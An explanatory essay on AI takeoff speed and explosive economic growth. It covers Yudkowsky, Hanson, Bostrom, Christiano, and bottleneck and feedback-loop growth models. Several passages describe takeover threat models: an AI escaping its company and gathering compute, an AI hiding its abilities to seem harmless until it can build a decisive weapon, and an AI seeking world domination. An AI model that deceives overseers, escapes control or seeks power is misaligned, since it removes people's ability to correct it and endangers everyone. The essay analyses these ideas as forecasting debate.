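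Yudkowsky was willing to believe that nanotechnology would arrive gradually and that no group would gain a sudden advantage. Machines might first make 25% of their own parts, then 50%, then 99%, and still need one expensive chip from outside. Several countries could reach each stage at about the same time. A group that could copy its factories would still have to design and debug weapons or other means of control.

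He worried more about what would follow. In his example, several groups in such a world are racing to run human minds as software, and one succeeds a day before the rest. If its software researchers think 10,000 times as fast as people, they do more than a year's work in the first hour. If they use that work to become ten times faster again, they do over eleven years' work in the second hour. Yudkowsky used this scenario to argue that even a small lead can become decisive when a group does its own research and manufacturing, though he did not expect this particular future.

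The conclusion depends heavily on the technology. *Diamondoid bacteria nanobots* examines whether the nanobots in its title, the best-known version of the idea, are a deadly threat or a dead end. Its author consulted the physicist Philip Moriarty about experiments in atom-by-atom construction. Yudkowsky's 2013 paper describes another route that starts with biology. An AI learns to predict protein shapes, emails DNA sequences to laboratories that make proteins to order, and uses the proteins to build better molecular machines. Some of these laboratories promised results within 72 hours.

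The first step of that route has since happened, but very differently. In 2020 Google DeepMind's AlphaFold learned to predict the structures of many proteins with high accuracy. DeepMind published the method and the code, researchers everywhere used them, and nobody built a self-sufficient factory. A far more capable AI might do more with the same knowledge. But designing an industry evidently requires much more than predicting the shapes of proteins, including experiments that take time.

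### Whether economics already covers the case

Hanson did not dispute that feedback exists, but he objected that economists have long studied growth in which one advance makes others easier, and that new channels of growth have opened before. Whether an AI that redesigns itself is new or another example of a familiar process depends on which features one compares. He wanted to rely on comparisons that had already proved useful on past data. In the discussion under *Sustained Strong Recursion*, he added that if "recursion" means moving from y = F(t) to dy/dt = F(y), it was still an open question which AIs would do so. Yudkowsky agreed that most AIs would not.

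Yudkowsky replied that past data come from a world in which researchers' brains stayed the same. Astral Codex Ten quotes his example of a civilisation whose minds run a million times as fast as ours. They would live through the time from the birth of Socrates to the death of Alan Turing in about 21 hours. It would be strange if they still took a year and a half to design the next generation of chips. That interval resulted from how fast people think and work, so faster minds would shorten it.

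Ord's version of the Jones model uses ordinary growth equations, yet replacing researchers with AI can turn fading growth into explosive growth. Yudkowsky is therefore right that one cannot simply extend old trends. But the outcome depends on values that have to be measured, and the equations do not determine who benefits. If every laboratory can buy or copy the improvements, the whole industry might accelerate together.

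Yudkowsky accepted this in 2013 and listed conditions that would favour a local takeoff. It would be more likely if there were few leading projects, if they kept their research secret, and if their AIs were too different for one to use another's improvements. It would also be more likely if one project made a basic discovery that the others lacked, and if its AI could spread across much more hardware without splitting into separate agents. The last condition is that abilities rise so sharply near the end that a lead of days becomes a huge technological gap.

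Only a few companies now train the most capable models, and they publish less than they used to. But most of their models are variants of the same architecture, which makes it easier to apply one laboratory's ideas at another. Yudkowsky had expected AI designs to remain diverse, though he was already less sure by 2013. Open-source chess programs had improved faster because their developers shared algorithms, which persuaded him that a distributed takeoff was not completely unthinkable. He still leaned towards a local one, mainly because he thought the returns on reinvestment would be large enough to outweigh the other conditions.

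A distributed takeoff could also leave people out. He compares humans to a country that bars foreign investment. AIs could trade improvements with one another, but human brains cannot install those improvements, so humans could fall further behind.

### Crossover and decisive strategic advantage

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom presents the argument in a form that depends less on any one technology. He writes the rate at which an AI's intelligence improves as

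rate of improvement = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance.

Optimization power is the amount of skilled design effort that goes into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how strongly the system resists improvement. People supply nearly all of the effort at first, but the AI supplies more as it becomes more capable. Bostrom uses the term "crossover" for the point at which the AI contributes more than everyone else combined.

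Suppose outsiders contribute 100 units of effort to improving an AI. If the AI itself contributes 10, losing the outsiders would cut the rate of improvement by 91%. At the crossover, when the AI contributes 100, losing them would halve the rate. Once the AI contributes 900, losing them would reduce it by only 10%. A project well past the crossover could therefore keep its work secret with little loss of speed.

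This arithmetic treats the two kinds of effort as substitutes by adding them together. That is plausible for programmers whose work the AI can do, but much less plausible for chips, electricity or physical experiments. If outsiders supply an input that the AI's own effort can't replace, the project may pass the crossover in research and still stop when deliveries of that input stop.

Bostrom then considers when a leading project would gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a large enough lead in technology and other resources to achieve complete world domination. This depends on how the gap between projects compares with the length of the takeoff. Past technological races suggest roughly how long the gaps might be. The Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb about four years after the United States, and the United States launched a satellite less than four months after the Soviet Union.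 With either gap, the leader would finish a three-week takeoff before its rival began. In a two-year takeoff, a rival four months behind would be close to the leader for most of the way. Bostrom expects several projects to advance at once if the takeoff lasts decades.

Spying, staff who change employers and published results all shorten the gap during the takeoff, while the leader's growing ability to improve itself may lengthen it. *Modeling intelligence as a project-specific factor of production* extends Bostrom's model to trade between projects, and starts from the premise that rapid self-improvement alone is not enough to leave one agent in control. It also notes that the process could be hard to detect early on because it might need few outside inputs.

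A lead does not automatically bring domination. The United States was the only country with atomic bombs for four years and did not use them to take over the world. Bostrom suggests that an AI in the same position might behave differently. Governments face moral objections, internal disagreements and uncertainty about whether an attack would succeed, and an AI with a single set of goals might face fewer of these restraints. But early atomic bombs were few and slow to make, so the monopoly may never have given the United States a decisive advantage in Bostrom's sense.

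### What changed with deep learning

In 2008 Yudkowsky expected a takeoff to begin when an AI understood AI theory well enough to rewrite its own program. A reader of *Hard Takeoff* suggested that a successful AI's program would be short and that people would already have optimized it well. Most of the mind would be a vast number of learned connections that even the AI might not understand. The AI might then be unable to improve itself directly, though it could still design a better successor. This is a fair description of today's language models, whose developers write fairly compact training code while the training process sets billions of numbers.

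Yudkowsky has acknowledged that progress took a different path than he had expected. In 2017 he wrote that he would not have predicted the success of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, and that he had lost money betting against such rapid gains. He still counted its successor, AlphaGo Zero, as evidence for his side, because a single laboratory had built it and it surpassed centuries of human Go knowledge after days of playing against itself. But a Go program can generate all its own experience because the rules of the game are fixed and known. The example shows how fast a system can learn when it needs nothing from the outside world, and it is disputed whether AI research can proceed that way.

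In 2021 Yudkowsky said that deep learning had scaled and generalised much faster and earlier than in the picture he had defended against Hanson. He remained confident that an AI well above von Neumann's level could improve itself to superintelligence, but he thought AI might become much more capable before that simply because developers used more computing power and longer training. Nate Soares, his colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, went further in 2022. He wrote that people might stumble their way to extremely powerful AI before it did much self-improvement. He also guessed that he or Yudkowsky had earlier confused the threshold for self-improvement with other thresholds, such as the one between chimpanzees and humans.

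This revision makes a sudden jump less dependent on an AI that rewrites its own code, but it also weakens one reason to expect the jump in only one place. A secret algorithm may belong to a single project, but any project with enough money and chips can train a larger model. The cost keeps the number of such projects small, but still above one.

Yudkowsky and Soares still hold a strong version of the view. Their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) includes a story in which an AI escapes from one company, gathers computing power and relies on human helpers until it can do without them. Others, including Ord as well as Davidson and colleagues, accept the part of the argument that links rapid self-improvement to concentrated power.

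*AI 2027*, a scenario that the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, falls between the two extremes. An American company automates its AI research and within months has AI that surpasses human ability, while a Chinese rival follows closely. The leading AI never becomes strong enough to ignore its rival, and in both endings the two systems make a deal. The American system still needs people's factories and cooperation to build a robot economy, even after it becomes far more intelligent than they are.

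## The case that scarce inputs will hold growth back

Even the superhuman AI in *AI 2027* relies on people's factories until it has built its own. Many economists think this dependence will keep growth modest for decades, however capable AI becomes. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Charles Jones (2026) accepts that machines may one day perform every task a person can. But he expects "weak links", the essential tasks that machines cannot yet do, to delay most of the gains until machines can do the vast majority of essential tasks. A desktop computer now has about 100 million times as many transistors as people could use in the 1970s, but its owner is not 100 million times as productive, because someone still has to choose which hypothesis to test. AI systems now make some of those choices, but the argument only requires that some essential tasks remain slow.

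Income per person in the United States has grown by about 2% a year for 150 years. *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (Conversable Economist, 2026) notes that electric light, the combustion engine, antibiotics and the internet all arrived in that time without visibly changing the long-run rate. So a technology can transform daily life without speeding up growth. The record is weaker evidence about AI, because none of those inventions could take over most of the work of inventing.

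Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones formalized the argument in 2017 by modeling production as many tasks that complement one another. As machines take over more of the tasks, output is limited by how much people can do of the rest. Jones and Tonetti (2026) build on this model in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* and note that the model also allows explosive growth if AI fully automates the production of both goods and ideas. The dispute is therefore mostly about how long the last tasks will take to automate, and how much they will hold back output in the meantime.

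### Baumol's cost disease

In the 1960s, the economist William Baumol pointed out that performing a string quartet takes as many musicians and as much time as it did two centuries earlier. Factory workers produce far more per hour than they used to, and their wages have risen. Orchestras have to raise musicians' pay too, or the musicians will find other jobs, so concerts become more expensive relative to manufactured goods. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease. If two products are complements, people don't buy enough extra of the cheaper one to make up for its falling price, so a larger share of their spending goes to the more expensive one.

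Suppose people spend half their income on each of two products, with σ at 0.5. Productivity in making the first rises by 10% a year, productivity in making the second never changes, and workers can move freely between them. At first the economy grows by about 5% a year. After 48 years, workers can make the first product a hundred times as fast, but it accounts for only 9% of spending. The economy then grows by about 0.9% a year, even though productivity in making the first product is still rising by 10% a year.

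Computers have followed this pattern since 2000. Jones and Tonetti report that computers' share of income in American private business rose from about 3.7% to 4.3% in the late 1990s and has since fallen to 3.0%, while computing power has multiplied. Benjamin Jones explains in *How AI Could Benefit Workers, Even If It Displaces Most Jobs* (AI Frontiers) that computers do a huge number of tasks so cheaply that many of their services are free to users, unlike housing and haircuts. The income figures come from a 2024 release, so they include little of the later boom in AI data centres.

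Baumol's argument also bears on whether a takeoff would be local. If a project sells only abundant machine thinking, its share of world income may fall as it produces more, because buyers spend more of their money on whatever is still scarce. If it were the only seller, it could keep its price high by restricting supply, but this would slow the growth of output. It would do better to get control of the scarce inputs.

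### How high the ceiling is

The earlier example with two inputs had a ceiling, and an economy with many tasks has one too. Start with one unit of every task and a total output of 1. When σ is 0.5, output is 1 divided by the average of (1 ÷ amount) across all tasks. If a share x of the tasks becomes unlimited, those tasks add nothing to the average. It falls to 1 − x, so

output = 1 ÷ (1 − x).

This assumes that workers can't change jobs. If everyone moves to the remaining tasks, each of those tasks gets 1 ÷ (1 − x) times as much labour as before, and

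output = 1 ÷ (1 − x)².

When half of the tasks become unlimited, output can double if workers stay where they are and quadruple if they move. For other values of σ, the power to which 1 ÷ (1 − x) is raised is σ ÷ (1 − σ) if workers stay and 1 ÷ (1 − σ) if they move. Jones and Tonetti use a σ of 0.3, which gives lower ceilings:

| Share of tasks unlimited | σ = 0.5, workers stay | σ = 0.5, workers move | σ = 0.3, workers stay | σ = 0.3, workers move |
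|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 4 | 1.3 | 2.7 |
| 90% | 10 | 100 | 2.7 | 27 |
| 99% | 100 | 10,000 | 7.2 | 720 |

The columns for workers who move assume that people did every task at the start and are equally good at all of them. Real workers would need time to retrain, and some would do worse in their new jobs.

Jones and Tonetti apply the version without movement to the present economy, using shares of spending instead of shares of tasks. Software accounts for about 2% of American GDP, so unlimited free software would raise GDP by about 2% if σ is 0.5, and by about 0.9% if σ is 0.3. They also consider AI that can do an unlimited amount of all the cognitive work people now do, which they put at a third of GDP. GDP then rises by about 19% if σ is 0.3, roughly what nine years of ordinary growth would add, and more than triples if σ is 0.75.

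The 19% figure assumes that the displaced workers stay idle. If they all took up the remaining human jobs and did them equally well, the same production function would give a gain of 48%. That is still a small gain from unlimited thinking, but the estimate depends heavily on what the displaced workers do next.

The ceiling also rises as machines take over more tasks. With σ at 0.5 and workers who move, raising x from a half to nine tenths lifts the ceiling from 4 to 100. The ceiling rises by about 4% a year if this takes eighty years, or 38% a year if it takes ten. Growth can therefore be explosive for a time even with strong bottlenecks, if machines take over the remaining tasks fast enough.

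Jones and Tonetti measure this speed by the automation rate, which is the percentage of people's remaining tasks that machines take over each year. They estimate that it has averaged 1.7% in American private business since 1950. If workers move, the ceiling rises each year by about the automation rate divided by 1 − σ, so with σ at 0.3, it would rise by 2.4% a year at the historical average rate. A 15% annual rise would require an automation rate of about 10%, nearly six times that average.

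### How strong bottlenecks have been

Jones and Tonetti base their σ on studies of how easily firms substitute capital for labour. A review of many such studies found an average elasticity of 0.3, and two more recent papers found 0.4 to 0.5 and 0.5 to 0.7. Jones and Tonetti treat these estimates as upper limits on σ between tasks, because firms can respond to expensive labour by automating more tasks, which makes capital and labour look more interchangeable than the tasks are.

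These values are all well below 1, but the differences among them greatly affect how much output could grow. Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux* describes simulations with GATE, a model of AI and growth whose default setting corresponds to a σ of about 0.6. If the output of nine tenths of tasks became unlimited and workers moved to the remaining tenth, total output could rise 27-fold with σ at 0.3 and about 316-fold with σ at 0.6.

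Jones and Tonetti also estimate how much of past growth came from automation. At the point where a firm becomes willing to replace workers with a machine, the two cost the same, so the switch itself adds nothing to productivity. Productivity rises afterwards because machines improve faster than people do, by at least 3.6 percentage points a year in private business. They calculate that if firms had stopped automating new tasks in 1950, private business would have lost 87% of its growth in total factor productivity (output per combined unit of labour and capital) between then and 2023. Better machines for the tasks already automated would have helped little, because the tasks left to people would have limited overall growth. Bottlenecks have therefore been a strong limit on growth in the past, and the economy grew by automating them one after another.

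The 87% figure is less reliable than it looks because Jones and Tonetti had no records of which tasks firms had automated. They instead asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to list the tasks in each industry and estimate how far firms had automated each one in each decade. It estimated that machines did about a third of private business tasks in 1950 and 81% in 2023. Jones and Tonetti call this measurement "heroic". If the true automation rate was half as high, the minimum gap between how fast machines and people improve falls from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1.

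### Two simulated futures

Jones and Tonetti then simulate a loop in which ideas improve machines, machines take over more tasks, and the extra output pays for more research. Research also becomes more automated. In their first simulation, machines keep improving at the historical pace of private business. Growth rises from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13% higher than they would be with constant growth.

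Jones and Tonetti run this simulation with three assumptions about the last tasks: machines eventually do everything, people always keep 3% of tasks, or the human share shrinks towards zero without reaching it. The three paths are indistinguishable for about 75 years. Growth then explodes if machines do everything, but eventually falls towards 0.5% a year if people keep 3% of tasks. That is the assumed rate at which people get better at their work.

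In the second simulation, machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, 9.5 percentage points a year faster than people. Growth starts at 4.2%, passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. Income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a critical reply, discusses a version of the paper in which growth reaches 13% by 2040 in the fastest case. Jones and Tonetti regard the two simulations as extremes and expect a mixture.

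The first simulation is better evidence for a slow start than for any particular long-run outcome. Jones and Tonetti set the automation rate at 1.7% a year, just below the threshold for explosive growth. By their own approximation, growth eventually explodes if the rate starts above about 1.75% and the human share of tasks shrinks towards zero. The second simulation starts with growth about twice as fast as it actually is, so its early dates are probably too soon.

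### Five conditions for double-digit growth

In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, the economists Ben Moll and Alex Imas (2026) call growth above 10% a year in advanced economies extremely unlikely over the next 10 to 15 years, even though they think an explosion in AI capabilities is already under way and will continue. They consider 4–5% a much more reasonable baseline, though they say it is not a forecast. They recommend asking how much richer people will be in fifteen years before choosing a growth rate. Becoming twice as rich in that time requires growth of 4.7% a year. At 16.6% a year, people would be ten times as rich in fifteen years and a hundred times as rich in thirty.

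Moll and Imas argue that double-digit growth needs five assumptions to hold at once. The first, that automation is fast and reaches the whole economy, is the most demanding, given the sixfold increase in the automation rate calculated above. AI that did all office work within five years would still leave construction, nursing and repairs to people until robots could do them.

They also assume that people keep spending heavily on whatever machines produce. If spending shifts to messy jobs, scarce physical inputs or services that people want from other people, Baumol's cost disease sets in. In *What will be scarce?*, Imas expects a growing "relational sector", where customers pay partly for the human provider. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, mention childcare, sport and religious services as possible examples. GDP might overstate the slowdown, because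 it can miss the benefits of services that become free.

The third assumption is that someone buys the output and that firms invest to produce it. If machines replace most workers, people who depend on wages will have less to spend. But the lost wages become income for the owners of capital, who tend to save a larger share, and those savings could fund investment. Trammell and Korinek find that in standard models, saving can't fall fast enough to prevent growth from accelerating once machines can replace labour. This makes a permanent shortage of investment unlikely, though a slump in demand could still interrupt growth for years.

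Fourth, AI-driven cyberattacks must not destroy much economic value. Charles Jones argues that weak links slow the benefits of AI but may speed up its dangers. An attacker who disables one essential part of the economy, such as the financial system, can stop everything that relies on it.

The last assumption is that AI automates research and makes technology advance explosively. Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, finds that research has bottlenecks too. In his model, if machines account for a fifth of a laboratory's spending, making them 10% more productive speeds up progress by only about 2%. As the machines get better, each further improvement helps less. If the elasticity of substitution (σ) between research tasks is 0.5, a laboratory with unlimited machine ability at half of its tasks can progress at most four times as fast as one without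 machines, even if it moves its whole budget to the other half. An economy can therefore face bottlenecks both in research and in using the results.

Double-digit growth may not need all five assumptions. Trammell and Korinek conclude that fully automating production would greatly raise the growth rate even without automated research, because machines could build more machines. Automating only research might not be enough. To build more machines, though, machines would have to do physical work as well as office work, so the first assumption becomes even more important.

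Moll has bet his own money on slow growth, though Imas has not. *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) records the terms that Moll and four others agreed on 15–16 August 2026. The fast-growth side wins if, in any quarter up to the end of 2033, real GDP per person in the United States is at least 15% above its previous peak, which must be at least a year old. Using the peak excludes rebounds from recessions, and AI systems do not count as people. The philosopher William MacAskill staked $10,000 against Moll's $40,000, and the other bettors used the same 4:1 odds. In total, the bettors staked $60,000 on fast growth and $240,000 against it.

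At these odds, the fast-growth side should expect to profit if the chance of such growth is above 20%. A sceptic who thought the chance was 10% could therefore reasonably take the other side, so the bet doesn't show that Moll thinks explosive growth is almost impossible. Moll would win if the economy stagnated, but also if income per person grew by 14% every year, which is below the threshold but would double income in just over five years.

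### Why the forecasts differ so much

Moll and Imas quote several much higher forecasts from people close to the AI industry. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has said that AI could push growth to about 10–15% a year. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, has written that growth could reach 30% a year or more within the next decade. The Anthropic researcher Sholto Douglas advises people to expect "economic doublings" in the 2030s, which Moll and Imas take to mean growth of 100% a year. But Anthropic's own economic model produces double-digit growth only in its "extreme" scenario.

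Economists disagree almost as widely among themselves. *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham, 2025) compares their forecasts and assumptions. The lowest forecast comes from Daron Acemoglu, who expects AI to add no more than about 0.07 percentage points a year to productivity growth over ten years. He assumes that AI can help with 20% of tasks and that firms will find it profitable to automate 23% of those, or 4.6% of all tasks. In his estimate, labour costs on these tasks fall by 27% on average. Because labour is only part of a task's cost, total productivity rises by at most 0.71% over the decade.

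Acemoglu also expects AI to do poorly at tasks where success is hard to check. According to AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy*, his examples are diagnosing a cough, hiring the right person and teaching a class of teenagers. Displaced workers would move into these kinds of jobs, where AI helps little.

Most of the forecasts from banks and public institutions that Cunningham lists fall between Acemoglu's figure and about 1.5 percentage points of extra growth a year. Added to ordinary growth of 2%, this gives at most about 3.5%, so Moll and Imas's 4–5% is optimistic by these standards. At the other end, Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh find growth of about 18% a year if AI automates all work within twenty years. Epoch AI's GATE model gives 30% a year by 2035 with its default settings, though its lead author, Ege Erdil, has said he doesn't expect American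 growth to average 30% over the next ten years.

Korinek and Suh also assume that tasks are complements, with σ below 1. Their growth rate is far above Acemoglu's mainly because they assume that machines take over every task in twenty years, while he assumes that machines take over 4.6% of them in ten. Growth forecasts can therefore differ greatly even among people who agree that bottlenecks are strong.

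Amodei and Aschenbrenner are also not typical of people who work on AI, at least in one survey. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* compares the views of academic economists, AI company employees, AI policy researchers, skilled forecasters and the public. The median respondent in every group expects substantial advances in AI by 2030, and economic growth of 2.5% a year. When the researchers asked respondents to assume extremely rapid AI progress by 2030, the growth forecast for 2050 rose only to 3.5%, as Marginal Revolution's *Economists on AI and economic growth and employment* (2026) reports. Surveys like this collect opinions and can't test the models behind them. But the responses suggest that many people who expect AI to become much more capable don't expect output to keep pace.

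### Whether AI can remove the weak links

*Weak links and limits to economic growth*, a post by Bayesian Investor, accepts that bottlenecks can limit growth but predicts that people will stop being a bottleneck by about 2030. On this view, AI that learns a wide range of tasks breaks with the historical trend, and robots will soon do ordinary physical work as well as a typical person. Charles Jones's examples of work that may long need people include caring for a confused patient at night and rewiring an old building. Bayesian Investor predicts that machines will outperform people at whichever of those tasks growth requires, and expects growth of at least 30% a year by 2040. Once machines do all the tasks growth requires, the elasticity of substitution (σ) between machine and human tasks no longer matters. The forecast depends heavily on robots. The post argues that the remaining work on them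 is mostly ordinary hardware engineering, but robots that work in a demonstration still have to become cheap, reliable and numerous.

*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) criticises the structure of Jones and Tonetti's model, in which new ideas improve machines at all tasks according to a fixed pattern. In practice, a task that holds back the whole economy is very profitable to automate, so companies would direct research towards it. The model also has no separate loop in which AI research improves AI, and Jones and Tonetti fitted it to decades of data, little of it from the past few years. Two suggested changes are to count AI systems as digital workers whose number can grow with investment, and to let better machines make people more productive at the tasks that remain human.

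These objections are reasonable, and the one about directed research is probably the strongest. But expensive labour has always encouraged automation, so the historical automation rate already includes some of this effect. The reply concedes that suggesting extensions is far easier than building them into a model, and it gives no alternative growth forecast.

In Epoch AI's competing model, GATE, growth can exceed 20% a year when AI has automated only 30% of economically useful tasks, though growth above 30% requires automating close to 50–70%. This is consistent with a ceiling on output, because output can rise quickly until it nears the ceiling. With σ at 0.6, unlimited machine work on 30% of tasks could raise output about 2.5-fold if workers moved to the remaining tasks. An economy growing by 20% a year would reach that limit in five years. To keep growing as fast after that, it would need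 further automation or some other source of progress.

If machines eventually did all the work, natural resources could become the next bottleneck. Trammell and Korinek doubt that this would stop growth soon. Natural resources account for less than 5% of income, and people use less than one five-thousandth as much energy as reaches the Earth in sunlight. In one of their models, land's share of income stays at 5% and machines can replace labour. Long-run growth is then twenty times the rate of technological progress, so progress of 1% a year would produce growth of 20%. This holds only if the elasticity of substitution (σ) between land and other inputs is 1. If it is lower, land eventually limits output. Long before then, the economy would have to build the mines, power stations and factories that turn resources into machines, which could delay growth for years.

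## The case that links between sectors speed growth up

Some people who expect fast growth count interdependence among its causes. They argue that an improvement in one sector spreads to others and comes back as more money, better equipment or more researchers. For example, an AI laboratory can run short of chips, electricity or customers, but it also gains whenever the industries that supply it or buy from it advance, and its AI can help them advance.

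### Christiano's doubling criterion

Paul Christiano, the AI researcher who disputed Yudkowsky's use of the chimpanzee example, made an early version of this argument in 2018. He expects AI well short of superhuman ability to be extremely useful, and he expects companies to spread it through the economy before anyone builds something much more powerful. He therefore predicts that world output will double over some four-year period that ends before the first one-year period in which it doubles. He also expects an eight-year doubling before a two-year one.

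An economy must grow 19% a year to double in four years, and 100% to double in one. Astral Codex Ten puts the current doubling time at about 25 years, or 2.8% a year, which is slower than Hanson's average for the past century or so. Christiano's "slow takeoff" is slow only compared with a jump straight from ordinary growth to annual doublings. Growth of 19% is nearly twice the rate that Moll and Imas consider extremely unlikely.

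Christiano expects a gradual takeoff mainly because people can usually build a slightly worse version of a machine a little earlier, and the worse version is usually almost as useful. If a company could take over the world with an AI that cost a certain sum, then someone could have spent half as much six months earlier and made enormous profits, which would attract more investment. Christiano expects the industry to be investing trillions of dollars by the time AI does most AI research, so a project that wanted to pull ahead would have to outdo all of that effort. Progress would still speed up. For example, AI might double the whole field's productivity, double it again after six months, and again after another three. He is not certain of any of this, and Astral Codex Ten reports that he gives a fast takeoff about one chance in three.

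Yudkowsky replied in 2021 that he expected growth to stay at around 5% a year until an AI suddenly killed everyone. No year of 30% growth would come first. He gave several reasons why powerful AI might leave little trace in output beforehand:

- Regulation delays the use of new technology. Researchers can already design a vaccine in a day, and most of the wait is for permission to sell it, so an AI that did the design in an hour would hardly help. An AI company might be able to build a true self-driving car years before anyone could legally sell one.
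- An AI might hide what it can do. Astral Codex Ten imagines an AI with an IQ of 200 that doubles every six months and needs 800 to build a decisive weapon. Its best plan is to seem harmless for a year.
- Small improvements can have large effects near a threshold. If each neutron in a reactor leads to 0.999 new ones, the reaction shrinks to about one part in 22,000 after 10,000 generations. With 1.001, it grows about 22,000-fold.

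Christiano answered that weaker versions of the dangerous system would also exist. If one AI could improve itself to superintelligence in a day, an AI from some years earlier could have done it in a month, and the earlier AI would have started the takeoff.

The neutron example shows that a smooth improvement in design can produce an abrupt change in growth. The amount of warning people get depends on how long AI stays near the threshold, which the example doesn't show. Astral Codex Ten makes an unreliable estimate from the chimpanzee comparison, which it calls forced. Humans' ancestors took about seven million years to get from roughly chimpanzee level to the present, which is 1.4% of the 500 million years since the Cambrian period. The same fraction of AI's history since 1955 is about one year, too short for a four-year doubling.

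The arguments from regulation and deception are better, but they concern economic output rather than AI capability. If they are right, Christiano's criterion could fail even if AI improves as smoothly as he expects. *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* therefore argues against using economic output to measure a takeoff. One reader of the post suggested watching the share prices of companies such as Google, which could rise on expected profits even if output did not.

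Yudkowsky had also doubted that AI would attract investment on the scale Christiano described. The evidence so far supports Christiano, because companies have doubled the world's stock of AI computing power every seven months since 2022. This investment makes it less likely that a cheap, obscure project will get far ahead. But it doesn't settle whether economic output will double over a four-year period before it doubles within a single year, because most of the money so far has gone into building AI, and growth in the wider economy depends on using it.

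### Two sectors that improve each other

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) works out how strong the links between industries would have to be, which Christiano did not do. It uses a model of an "innovation network", in which research in one sector makes research in other sectors more productive.

Software and hardware are the simplest example. Let S be the quality of AI software and H the quality of computer hardware. With a fixed number of researchers and convenient units, the two grow at these rates:

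growth rate of S = H^φS ÷ S^βS

growth rate of H = S^φH ÷ H^βH

As before, each β stands for diminishing returns. The two φs (phi) measure spillovers between hardware and software. Better hardware lets software researchers run more experiments, and better software helps engineers design chips.

Software progress keeps up its pace only if the help from hardware makes up for the growing difficulty. In symbols, φS times the growth rate of H must be at least βS times the growth rate of S. For hardware, φH times the growth rate of S must be at least βH times the growth rate of H. Multiplying the two requirements together cancels the growth rates. The result is that growth explodes if

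φS × φH > βS × βH.

Suppose both βs are 0.5 and both technologies start at 1. Each then reaches the following levels, depending on the strength of the spillovers:

| Time | No spillovers | Both spillovers 0.4 | Both spillovers 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 12 | 58 | 1,024 |
| 10 | 36 | 1,024 | infinite |

With no spillovers, both sectors slow down. Spillovers of 0.4 in each direction help a great deal, but their product is 0.16, which is below 0.25, so growth still fades eventually. At 0.6 the product is 0.36 and growth explodes, although it would not in either sector alone. A strong spillover in one direction can make up for a weak one in the other, but if either is zero, the product is zero and there is no feedback loop between the sectors.

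This is the clearest way interdependence can speed up a takeoff. A researcher who studied only software could measure its diminishing returns correctly, conclude that progress must slow, and still be wrong about software and hardware combined.

### How output pays for researchers

Computers already help engineers design better computers without causing explosive growth, partly because people still do the research. A richer country can pay scientists more and hire some from other jobs, but it can't quickly increase the number of able people. It can buy more machines, but each additional machine adds less when the number of workers stays the same. For both reasons, higher output doesn't boost further growth enough for growth to keep accelerating.

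AI that does research removes this limit, because money can buy chips that run AI researchers. If an economy spends 2% of its output on running AI researchers, then doubling its output pays for twice as many of them, even if chips and software haven't improved. Their discoveries then raise output again. Davidson and colleagues call this the economic feedback loop, and they call the spillovers between research sectors the technological feedback loop. The two loops strengthen each other, since better chips and software let the economy run more AI workers for the same money.

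*Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a column for general readers by Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, expresses the test in dollars. Growth is explosive if every dollar the economy spends on running AI eventually returns more than a dollar of output. One of the four economists, Anton Korinek, now works at Anthropic's research institute but did this research at the University of Virginia.

### The condition for explosive growth

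The full model has four kinds of work. AI performs a share fY of the tasks in producing goods and services, fS in software research, fH in hardware research and fA in research for the rest of the economy. Labour receives a share 1 − α of all income. Growth becomes explosive if

fY + fS/βS + fH/βH + fA/((1 − α)βA) > 1.

To see why, we can trace how a 1% rise in the number of AI workers leads to still more AI workers. The number of AI workers the economy can run depends on how much it spends on chips, how good the chips are and how efficiently the software uses them.

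1. In production, the additional workers raise the effective supply of labour by fY%. Once the economy has built enough other capital to match, output rises by fY%, and so does spending on chips.
2. In software research, they raise research effort by fS%, which eventually improves software by fS/βS%.
3. In hardware research, they improve chips by fH/βH%.
4. In other research, they improve general technology by fA/βA%. This raises output by somewhat more, because a more productive economy also builds more capital, and dividing by 1 − α accounts for that.

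Adding the four effects gives the further percentage increase in AI workers caused by the original 1% increase. This sum is comparable to Yudkowsky's k, so the gains run out if it is below 1 and keep growing if it is above 1.

The values of β come from historical estimates of how much progress additional research has produced. For software, βS is about 1, so doubling research effort eventually doubles efficiency. For hardware, βH is about 0.2, so the same doubling makes chips 32 times as good. For the rest of the economy, βA is 3.1, so it raises productivity by only 25%.

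Labour's share of income is roughly 60%, which makes the last term about 0.54 times fA. If AI performs the same share of tasks everywhere, the condition becomes f × (1 + 1 + 5 + 0.54) > 1. Dividing 1 by 7.54 gives a threshold of 13.3%, the 13% that Davidson and colleagues report. At that threshold, the four kinds of work contribute as follows:

| Where AI performs 13.3% of tasks | Multiplied by | Contribution |
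|---|---|---|
| Production | 1 | 0.13 |
| Software research | 1 | 0.13 |
| Hardware research | 5 | 0.67 |
| Other research | 0.54 | 0.07 |
| Total | | 1.00 |

Two thirds of the total comes from hardware research. If AI works only on software and hardware research, the threshold is 1 ÷ 6, or 17%. If it works only on hardware research, the threshold is 20%. If it works only on software research, full automation brings the sum to exactly 1, and the outcome depends on whether βS is slightly below or above 1. Nobody can measure βS precisely enough to tell.

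According to the column, automating a task in hardware research has about ten times the effect of automating one in final goods production. In the condition above, that ratio is five, and the ratio between hardware research and other research is closer to ten.

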